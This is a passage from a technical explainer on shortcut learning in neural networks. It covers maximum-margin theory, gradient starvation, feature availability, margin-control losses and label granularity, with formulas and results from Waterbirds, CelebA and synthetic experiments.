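$$0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k} ,$$

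the maximum-margin classifier has $B w_z > w_y$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. In words, the shortcut contributes more to its scores than the core feature if exceptions are rare, noise inputs are plentiful and the shortcut is large. The margin of a new exception then averages $w_y - B w_z$, a negative number, so accuracy on that group is at most 50%.

The proof compares classifiers that rely on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut with those that rely more on the shortcut. For the first set, convex duality gives a lower bound on the squared norm of about $10k/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $k$. For the second set, the shortcut-plus-noise construction shows that the smallest squared norm is at most about $4k/d + 1/B^2$. This is below the lower bound for the first set, so the maximum-margin classifier must belong to the second. The factor of 10 in the lower bound comes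 from the condition on $k$, while the condition on $B$ keeps $1/B^2$ small and the condition on $d$ limits interference between noise lists. In the made-up case above, the lower bound is about 0.14, so no classifier in the first set can have a squared norm close to 0.010.

Working through the proof gives a value of about 5.6 million for $C_1$, so even a single exception among 1,000 examples would need some 45 million inputs. The team also derives a corollary in which the model has fewer inputs than training examples, which matters because many researchers blame shortcuts on overparameterisation. With the same constants, the corollary applies only to training sets of more than 100 million examples. Proofs like this one seldom aim for small constants, and the made-up case needs far fewer inputs. Still, the theorem proves that such datasets exist but gives no guarantee for a dataset of ordinary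 size.

It also does not cover the team's own experiment. With about 100 exceptions and 300 inputs, $4k/d$ is about 1.3, more than the squared weight the core feature needs. According to the mixing formula, the maximum-margin classifier would take about 57% of its margin from the core feature and 43% from the shortcut. Interference between so many noise lists should increase the squared weight the noise needs and shift the mix further towards the core feature. The trained classifier instead relied on the shortcut more than twice as much as on the core feature, so the maximum margin probably does not fully explain that result.

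Another run from the same paper does match the explanation that reliance on the shortcut depends on how hard the exceptions are to fit. With 200 inputs and 1,000 examples, a linear classifier kept some weight on the shortcut but reached 100% test accuracy. The exceptions are harder to fit when there are fewer noise inputs.

Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, penalises large weights during training. In a version with 800 inputs, the best penalty Puli and colleagues tried raised test accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger ones lowered it again. They suggest that a tight limit on the norm of the weights favours the shortcut because the model can use it with the smallest weights.

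### Geometric and statistical skews

Without the noise inputs, the shortcut no longer helps the classifier reach the margin with a smaller weight norm. With only $y$ and $Bz$ as inputs, an exception requires $w_y - B w_z \ge 1$, so any positive weight on the shortcut requires extra weight on the core feature. The maximum-margin classifier therefore ignores the shortcut completely, even if 99% of the examples follow it. Nagarajan and colleagues start from this four-point dataset, an abstract version of the cows and camels. They find two properties of real images that it lacks and call them skews.

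The first reason is geometric. The core feature in real images consists of many measurements that together separate the classes, some examples more easily than others, rather than a single number that equals the label. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the classifiers' norm grew with the number of training images. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

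A minority group has few examples, so core-feature weights with a small norm can separate it. Separating the entire training set with core features takes a larger norm. The total norm is therefore smaller when the shortcut handles the majority and the core features get just enough weight to separate the minority. The core features fit the exceptions here, with weights that suit only a few examples, whereas noise fits them in the model of Puli and colleagues.

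Let $r$ be the norm that the minority requires divided by the norm that the whole training set requires, in both cases with core features only. For a shortcut that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1 .$$

If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole set, $r$ is 1, the upper limit is zero and the shortcut gets no positive weight. If $r$ is 0.04, the shortcut has a weight of at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut then reduces each margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies any example with a margin near 1. For $r$ above 0.25, the lower limit is negative and no longer guarantees that the shortcut gets positive weight.

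The second skew is statistical, and it arises because training stops. On the four-point dataset, gradient descent should end with no weight on the shortcut, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that the shortcut's share of the weights barely moved after a while, at a level that was higher for stronger correlations. A short calculation with $B = 1$ and the loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like cross-entropy, shows why. A share $p$ of the examples follows the shortcut, so the average loss is

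$$p\,e^{-(w_y + w_z)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_y - w_z)} .$$

The gradient for the shortcut weight $w_z$ is zero when the two terms are equal, at $w_z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.5 for $p = 0.95$. The shortcut weight rises to this value and stays there. The core weight keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of the training time $t$, because the gradient shrinks as the loss does. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight therefore falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Halving the ratio reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total.

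Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for a broader class of tasks. In the four-point dataset, the leftover weight causes no errors, because the core weight soon exceeds 1.5 and the exceptions are then classified correctly. Errors appear if the shortcut is stronger in the test data than in training, or if some examples have a weaker core feature.

Slow convergence may also explain the result of the 300-input experiment. With $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the first gradient step gives the shortcut about 80 times as much influence on the score as the core feature. The classifier may not have recovered from this start even at a training loss of $10^{-9}$, because the loss can be tiny long before the direction of the weights settles.

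Duplicating images makes it possible to test the effect of statistical skew separately from that of geometric skew. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on which examples are present, so ten copies of an example have the same effect on it as one. Copies do change the average loss, and therefore the path of gradient descent. Nagarajan and colleagues made a control dataset in which every image appeared once with a shortcut that matched its label and once with the opposite shortcut. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which added a statistical skew without a geometric one. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on small colour photographs with a coloured line added. Both networks relied more on the shortcut when trained on the duplicated data than on the control data.

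### Losses that keep margins equal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut has unequal margins. Unless the noise cancels the difference, the score is $w_y + B w_z$ on majority examples and only $w_y - B w_z$ on exceptions. A classifier that uses a perfect core feature alone has the same margin everywhere. Puli and colleagues turn this into a second theorem for their data model. If there are fewer inputs than training examples, and a linear classifier has exactly the same margin $b$ on all of them, then with probability 1 its weights are

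$$w = [\,0,\; b,\; 0, \dots, 0\,] .$$

A model that uses the shortcut can have equal margins only if the noise offsets the shortcut exactly on every example, which random noise cannot do when the examples outnumber the weights. When the inputs outnumber the examples, the noise can offset it, so equal margins no longer imply that the model uses only the core feature. This limits what the theorem can establish about large networks.

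The team designed loss functions, which they call margin control, to push margins towards a common value. Ordinary cross-entropy always falls as the margin rises. A margin-control loss falls up to a certain point and then rises, so a margin can be too large. They tested four versions:

- Spectral decoupling, which an earlier team had proposed for a different reason, adds a penalty $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the sum is lowest at a margin of about 1.2.
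- Marg-log adds the gentler penalty $\lambda \log(1 + f(x)^2)$.
- σ-stitch follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond it.
- σ-damp multiplies the margin $m$ by $1 - \sigma(m/T)$ before computing the cross-entropy, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $T$ is a constant. The loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28\,T$.

The same linear model reached 100% test accuracy on the artificial data within 5,000 passes when trained with spectral decoupling, marg-log or σ-stitch, and came close with σ-damp.

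Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with these losses on Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose the settings once using group labels in the validation set, picking the model with the best worst-group accuracy, and once using only class labels, picking the model with the best accuracy averaged over the two classes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs.

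| Loss | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, class labels only | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, class labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (ERM) | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Marg-log | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Every margin-control loss beats cross-entropy in every column. The gain is 5 to 10 points on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it is 7 to 10 points when the groups are known and 13 to 19 when they are not. ERM loses much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds when the groups are unknown, probably because the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds.

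Two runs is a small sample, and ERM's standard deviation on CelebA with known groups was 9.4 points, about as large as the improvement. The other three comparisons are more reliable. The margin-control losses also have extra settings, including separate ones for each class, which the team tuned on validation data. These settings could account for some of the gain, since the worst group in both datasets belongs to the one rare class.

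None of the losses approaches the 100% seen on artificial data, which may be partly due to label errors. The team trained a σ-damp model on 5,000 CelebA portraits with equal numbers from each group, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour, and worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. The portraits this model got wrong included many of blond people labelled "not blond". Hair colour, the core feature, therefore does not perfectly predict the label in CelebA, and some of the remaining errors are unrelated to a shortcut.

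### How far the linear results carry over

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss, so the argument about margins applies to it directly if the features stay fixed. In ordinary training, the features also change. They might come to represent the core feature more strongly, which would let the classifier use it with smaller weights, or to encode the identity of individual exceptions, which would make those exceptions easier to fit.

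Puli and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on their artificial data, using 100 inputs and 3,000 examples. Cross-entropy again gave less than 40% test accuracy, while the same network reached 100% with margin control. The linear calculation does not predict this failure. With about 300 exceptions and 100 inputs, $4k/d$ is 12, which is far too large for a linear classifier to favor fitting the exceptions with noise. But the network has about 20,000 weights and can fit them in ways that a linear classifier cannot. The similar outcome supports the claim that margins matter in networks, though the linear formula does not carry over.

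Further evidence comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues trained ERM with eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and only two gave a worst-group accuracy above 60%. Models trained with any of the margin-control losses exceeded 70% with all eight. At the best point in ERM's best run, the loss was about 0.4 for both majority and minority examples, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.7. The team argues that large steps and strong weight decay make training too unstable for margins to grow, so ordinary cross-entropy has an effect similar to margin control.

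Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied the learning rate in tasks with a fully informative core feature. In one of their datasets, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The left digit determines the label, and the brighter right digit matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the right digit, and the benefit extended to other datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Instead of explaining this through margins, Barsbey and colleagues emphasise that at a high learning rate the network makes confident mistakes on the exceptions to the shortcut. Cross-entropy is very large for confident mistakes, so these exceptions would strongly influence the weights. The finding about learning rates is therefore better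 established than the margin explanation for it.

A more direct challenge comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They analyse a linear network with squared loss, the squared difference between the score and a target of $+1$ or $-1$. This loss treats a score of 5 as an error even when the label is $+1$, so nothing drives the margins upwards. Their examples form clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land, and the examples within a cluster vary around its centre. In the simplest case, where the centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

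$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{s^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $s^2$ is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose the cluster centres have length 1, and the majority cluster has 47.5% of the data and the minority cluster 2.5%. If the variance is 0.001, the weights on the majority and minority directions are 1.00 and 0.96, so cluster size hardly matters. If the variance is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, and the classifier responds about ten times as strongly to the majority direction. Lim and colleagues also prove that a shortcut can dominate under spectral decoupling, and conclude that the tendency towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcuts.

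Their result is compatible with the theorem on equal margins because the two assume different data. With perpendicular centres, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land have no direction in common, so no single core feature covers both. Puli and colleagues assume the opposite extreme, a core feature with exactly the same value in every example of a class. Bird photographs lie somewhere between the two, since puffins and pelicans are both labelled waterbirds but have different shapes. If the core feature varies within a class, controlling the margins should help without removing the shortcut, and the Waterbirds results fit this expectation.

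Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, also study squared loss, but they assume that the label is a linear function of the core features plus random error. With enough examples, a plain fit learns, on average, no dependence on the spurious features. The dependence appears once they add a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. An engineer who tunes this penalty in the usual way, for the lowest error on ordinary test data, will make the model rely on the shortcut to some extent. Here the penalty explicitly imposes a preference for small weights, whereas in the model of Puli and colleagues gradient descent on cross-entropy produces that preference without any penalty. In both models the preference leads to reliance on the shortcut even though the core feature would be enough.

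The maximum margin describes the end of training, but the network starts relying on the background much earlier. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run, this reliance was already strong after one pass through the data. The network had not yet fitted the exceptions, so there was no positive smallest margin to enlarge.

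## Why the shortcut is learned first

The model in the Waterbirds run relied on the background early in training. Similarly, in a model with only two weights, the shortcut can have the larger weight after a single step of gradient descent.

### The first gradient step

In a simple linear model, each example has two inputs. The core feature is $\beta_c y$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\beta_c$ is the feature's size. The spurious feature is $\beta_s a$, where $\beta_s$ is its size and the attribute $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$, equals $y$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The score is $f = w_c \beta_c y + w_s \beta_s a$, and both weights start at zero.

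With cross-entropy, an example with input $x_j$ changes the weight $w_j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(1-p)\, y\, x_j ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At the start $p$ is 0.5 for every example. The product $y \cdot y$ is always 1, while $y \cdot a$ is $+1$ in a share $\alpha$ of the examples and $-1$ in the rest, which averages to $2\alpha - 1$. Over the whole training set, the first step is therefore

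$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\beta_c , \qquad \Delta w_s = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, $\beta_s = 2$ and $\beta_c = 1$, the spurious weight is 1.8 times the core weight. If the features had the same size, it would be only 0.9 times the core weight. So a model learns a shortcut that is right 95% of the time before a perfect core feature only if the shortcut is larger or, in a real network, easier to extract.

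The shortcut's lead over the core feature is larger in the score than in the weights, because the model multiplies each weight by its input again. The shortcut outweighs the core feature in the score by 3.6 to 1, so after one step the model classifies every majority example correctly and gets every exception wrong.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar result for very wide neural networks. Its condition is $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of a feature. The paper deliberately leaves strength undefined, but it corresponds to squared size in the two-weight model. If the condition holds, training begins with a period in which the expected loss is below $\log 2$ (the loss of a coin flip) on the majority group and above $\log 2$ on the minority group.

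They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, tested it on pictures of landbirds on land in three versions: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background settled much earlier than those for the bird. A bird without a background is unlike the training pictures, so the levels of the two sets of scores are hard to compare, but the difference in timing fits the theorem.

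A very wide network is easier to analyse because each weight moves so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. A function called the neural tangent kernel then gives the effect that a gradient step on one image has on the score of another. Lim and colleagues use this kernel to split the output of a network into components, called eigenfunctions, that training fits independently under squared loss. The remaining error in component $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, so the components with the largest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ come first. In their clustered data with perpendicular centres, the eigenvalue for cluster $k$ is

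$$\lambda_k = s^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 ,$$

with the same symbols as in the formula for the final weights: $s^2$ for the variance within clusters, $\pi_k$ for the cluster's share of the data and $\mu_k$ for its centre.

In the earlier example, the two clusters hold 47.5% and 2.5% of the data and have centres of length 1. With a variance of 0.001, the eigenvalues are 0.476 and 0.026. The network fits the majority direction about 18 times as fast, yet the two final weights are almost equal. With a variance of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.525, so the network fits the majority direction less than twice as fast, but its final weight is ten times as large. The majority direction's early lead and its larger final weight are therefore separate effects, and either can be strong when the other is weak.

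At least the early effect appears in real images. Lim and colleagues mapped the pixels that each component depends on in small convolutional networks. The components with the largest eigenvalues responded mostly to the background in Waterbirds, and to the background or the edges of the face in CelebA.

### Gradient starvation

The factor $1-p$ in the weight update starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the shortcut classifies an example correctly by that margin, the example contributes about a tenth as much to the core weight as it did at the start, even though the image still contains the core feature.

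The table shows the two-weight model trained with the values above and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column shows the same model trained without the spurious input.

| Steps | $1-p$, majority examples | $1-p$, exceptions | Core feature's part of the margin | The same without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

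The model takes more than 200 steps to classify the exceptions correctly, whereas without the shortcut it would classify every example correctly after one step.

Researchers call this gradient starvation. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones in the same class. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

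$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0 ,$$

that is, if making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that occur together in the same examples. The proof covers very wide networks trained on two classes with cross-entropy and a small penalty on the weights.

A slight change in the data can make a network learn a shortcut. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal coordinate almost exclusively. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation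 and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling to stop the learning of one feature from slowing the learning of another. It is the penalty on large scores that Puli and colleagues later tested as a form of margin control. Pezeshki and colleagues tried it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour of a digit matches its label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. On images with colour and no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, but the ordinary one was far more confident. Spectral decoupling had evidently allowed the digit's shape to outweigh its colour.

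The experiment is weaker evidence that starvation caused the original failure. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, and the most accurate rule for the training data would use colour even without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that every method in this comparison was tuned on the test distribution. The first problem doesn't apply to their CelebA result, in which spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, though with four extra settings to tune.

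### Predictivity and availability

In the two-weight model, a single number, $\beta_s$, makes the shortcut easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, look for what plays this role in networks and images. They separate two properties of a feature:

- Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. For a feature with value $z_i$, it is the probability that the sign of $z_i$ equals $y$.
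- Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The team varied it by amplifying a feature, or by passing it through extra random nonlinear layers that the model had to undo.

Researchers generated datasets with two noisy features hidden in 100 inputs. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had a predictivity between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the features were noisy, even the statistically optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, which ranges from $-1$ to $+1$.

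When the core feature and the shortcut both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. At a predictivity of 0.85 and 64-fold amplification, networks with more layers were more biased toward the shortcut.

In an experiment with images, a circle's colour carried the shortcut, a square's colour carried the core feature, and the sizes of the two shapes varied. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even when the circle's colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, so their size alone could make them more available.

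A test on Waterbirds supports this. The team fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when the team enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. Since these changes don't affect the background's correlation with the label, the recovery is better evidence for availability than the order of learning alone.

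Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear models, but they did find bias once they added a single nonlinear hidden layer. This seems to conflict with the derivation above, in which a linear two-weight model favours the larger feature from its first step. A likely explanation is that they measured bias after training. Their features were noisy, so no linear classifier could fit every example, and the cross-entropy loss therefore had a single minimum. Amplifying a feature changes the path to that minimum but not the trained classifier's predictions. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the loss has no minimum, and training instead approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which does depend on feature size.

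They also prove that linear networks are unbiased between two equally predictive features, while networks with ReLU units, the usual nonlinearity, are biased towards the more available one. The theorem gives the direction of this bias but little information about its size. Its measure of sensitivity takes repeated derivatives with respect to each feature's amplification, and the features first differ in the ninth derivative.

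### Simple shortcuts and complex core features

A feature can also be hard to extract because the rule behind it is complicated. Networks tend to prefer the simplest features that lower the training error, which is called simplicity bias. According to *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), Shah and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly.

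Qiu and colleagues used strings of $+1$s and $-1$s so that they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly. The label was the parity (the product) of some of the entries, which formed the core feature, and the spurious feature was the parity of a smaller set. Parity gets much harder for a network to learn as the number of entries grows. In a typical run, the core feature used ten entries, the spurious one used four, and the two agreed in 90% of the examples. The network saw new examples throughout training, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

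The spurious feature delayed learning of the core feature, and the delay was longer when the spurious feature was simpler or its correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core one slowed learning. The strength of the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, above which training time rose sharply. The network still learned the core feature perfectly in the end, even when the two features agreed in 99% of the examples. When the training set was limited, the delay reduced accuracy.

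Some hidden units kept responding to the spurious feature while others learned the core feature, and the last layer kept using both.

The team also found that networks don't always learn the spurious and core features in separate phases. When they replaced parity with staircase functions, in which learning a simple part of the rule helps with the next part, the network learned both features at the same time. In such cases, the feature learned "first" is the one the network has learned more of at a given moment. This matters for methods that try to find the exceptions from a network's early mistakes.

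LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a small case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch. Each example has $d$ entries of $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the XOR function), the third entry is the shortcut, and the rest are noise. Neither of the first two entries correlates with the label on its own, so a linear model would get no signal from them. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers train, and it does not assume that the weights barely move.

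Both features grow at similar percentage rates at first, but the shortcut also gets a constant push about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the core feature's. The shortcut soon determines the sign of nearly every prediction. The majority examples then have large margins, so their gradients fade and the core feature's growth becomes exponentially small. After as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR alone, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. The network trains on new examples at every step, so a small training set is not the cause.

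The full theorem requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a fixed, larger share of exceptions, the network learned XOR later and kept the shortcut in separate units, as Qiu and colleagues had found. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with a simplified model of one hidden unit. If $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions, the shortcut settles where the margin it gives majority examples is

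$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} ,$$

and the core feature then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. If the core feature starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of training time when 5% of the examples are exceptions. At 1% it needs about 59 units, and at 0.1% about 400. This helps to reconcile the theorem with the full recovery that Qiu and colleagues saw at 99% agreement. The core feature can still win, but the waiting time grows without limit as the exceptions disappear.

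### The choice of optimiser

Plain gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is larger, which gives strong features an advantage. Muon, an optimiser used to train some large language models, removes this advantage by splitting each weight matrix's update into perpendicular directions and giving them all roughly the same size.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified version of the Muon optimizer in a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the components of the task one after another, strongest first, and takes time proportional to $1/s$ to learn a component of strength $s$. The simplified Muon learns all the components at the same speed and finishes the weaker ones first, because they have less far to go.

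Early reliance on strong features does not always seem to be harmful. If it were, Muon should resist shortcuts better than SGD. One experiment compared the two optimizers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose position gave away the digit in every training image. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

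One proposed explanation is that SGD learns the stronger feature first. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so SGD learns this core feature first, while Muon learns the digit and the pixel together. A bright pixel is stronger than the digit, so SGD learns the pixel shortcut first.

The comparison uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, but an engineer without test images that lack the pixel would not know when to stop. The pixel also matched the label in every training image, so training never penalised the networks for relying on it. The result should therefore be a better guide to which feature networks learn first than to how they train on data like Waterbirds.

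### When a saturated shortcut helps

Gradient starvation weakens the training signal from majority examples but not from the exceptions, which the shortcut gets wrong. In the two-weight model, the exceptions make up 5% of the data but supply about 40% of the gradient on the core weight after 50 steps. If the shortcut fits the majority examples well enough, the exceptions might supply most of that gradient.

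Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case where this may happen. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of five integers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They tested each run on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong label, and counted the run as a success if it ever classified all of them correctly. The table gives the number of successes out of 30 runs.

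| Share of training examples that follow the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

A stronger correlation hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang call the proposed mechanism shortcut saturation. Once the model can classify the majority examples using the shortcut, the loss on them is close to zero, and the exceptions to the correlation produce much larger gradients. At a 90% correlation, the exceptions' gradients were about 9 times as large as those of the majority examples in the small model and 17 times as large in the large one.

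The small model's ratio is best compared with 9, the point at which the two groups' total gradients are equal in size, since there are nine majority examples for every exception. In these runs, the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the small model had settled on the shortcut. Exceptions can therefore produce large gradients even when a model permanently fails to learn them. Only the larger model could use these gradients to build a different rule. The ratio of 17 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.

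Another possible explanation is that the correlation helps the larger model learn the parity of the sum. It rewards the model for computing the parity of one number, which is part of that calculation, and so may serve as a stepping stone, as in the staircase functions. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so the larger model failed there because it did not learn the parity of the sum, not because it relied on a useful shortcut. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational. The success was also fragile. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger models still reached a perfect score at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. The finding may not carry over to backgrounds in photographs, because recognising a lake is not part of recognising a duck.

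### Does simplicity bias always hurt?

The studies agree that networks tend to learn strong and simple features early, but disagree about the consequences. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can protect against overfitting when the dominant features also hold in the test data, because the network then ignores weaker features that might predict the label only by chance in the training set. Dragutinović and colleagues dispute earlier claims that the simplicity bias of SGD makes it worse than Muon on data with spurious features. Both positions depend on which feature is dominant. In Waterbirds it is the background, so neither argument implies that the bias is harmless there.

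A sharper conflict concerns what happens after the shortcut has given most examples a large margin. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the core feature then stops growing, while Chou and Hoang find that the exceptions gain enough influence to dislodge the shortcut. Part of the difference comes from the share of exceptions, which is vanishingly small in the theorem and 10% in the transformer runs. Model size also matters, because the one-layer transformers kept relying on the shortcut with the same 10% of exceptions.

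Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds run falls between these outcomes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after the first pass to 60.0%, so the network did learn something about birds from the exceptions. Once it had fitted every exception in the training set, almost no gradient remained to correct its errors on new exceptions.

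## What coarse labels leave out

Waterbirds merges CUB's 200 species into two classes. A network trained on it can bring its loss close to zero without telling a gull from a pelican, because both have the label "waterbird". The merging also raises the share of the loss that a network can remove by looking only at the background.

### How much the background reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty about a label in the same units as cross-entropy. For a label $Y$ whose classes have frequencies $p_k$, it is

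$$H(Y) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. This is the lowest average loss a classifier can reach without looking at the picture, by always answering with the class frequencies. A classifier that sees only the background $A$ can at best reach the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid A)$. The difference between the two is the information that the background carries about the label.

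Of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds, 1,113 show waterbirds, so the class label has an entropy of 0.54 nats. Only 56 of the 3,554 birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, which leaves 0.08 nats of uncertainty about the label. On water backgrounds, 184 of the 1,241 birds are landbirds, which leaves 0.42 nats. The weighted average is 0.17 nats, so knowing the background removes 0.37 of the original 0.54 nats.

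Suppose the same pictures had species labels. With about 24 photographs per species, the entropy of the label is close to $\log 200$, or 5.30 nats. If the background depends only on the coarse class, it still carries 0.37 nats of information about the label, because it indicates whether the bird is a waterbird but not which species it is within that class.

| | Two classes | 200 species |
|---|---|---|
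| Lowest loss without the picture | 0.54 | 5.30 |
| Lowest loss from the background alone | 0.17 | 4.93 |
| Share that the background removes | 69% | 7% |

The 7% is a minimum, because the background would carry more information about the species if some species of waterbird stood on water more often than others. That information could not exceed the background's own entropy of 0.57 nats, or 11% of the total.

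This calculation illustrates the incentive and does not predict what a network will do. Using the background reduces the loss by 0.37 nats in both tasks, so it is no less useful at the start of training with species labels. But species labels add a large amount of loss that the network can remove only by using the bird.

That remainder matters because of gradient starvation. With two labels, a classifier that has learned the background perfectly and nothing else gives the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.984 for a landbird on land. The factor $1-p$ is then 0.016, and the photograph has almost no further effect on the weights. With species labels, the same classifier gives the correct species a probability below 0.01, so the factor stays above 0.99. All 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land would then keep strengthening features of the bird, whereas with two labels most of that strengthening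 comes from the 240 exceptions.

### Common features and subclass features

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how labels affect the features a network learns. In its model, an image consists of many patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a cat's ears, others contain a feature specific to one subclass, and the rest are noise. All features are the same size and perpendicular to one another.

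An ordinary image, which the team calls easy, has about as many common patches as subclass patches. A hard image has no common patches. It contains faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of strong noise, so a network has to recognise the subclass feature to label it reliably.

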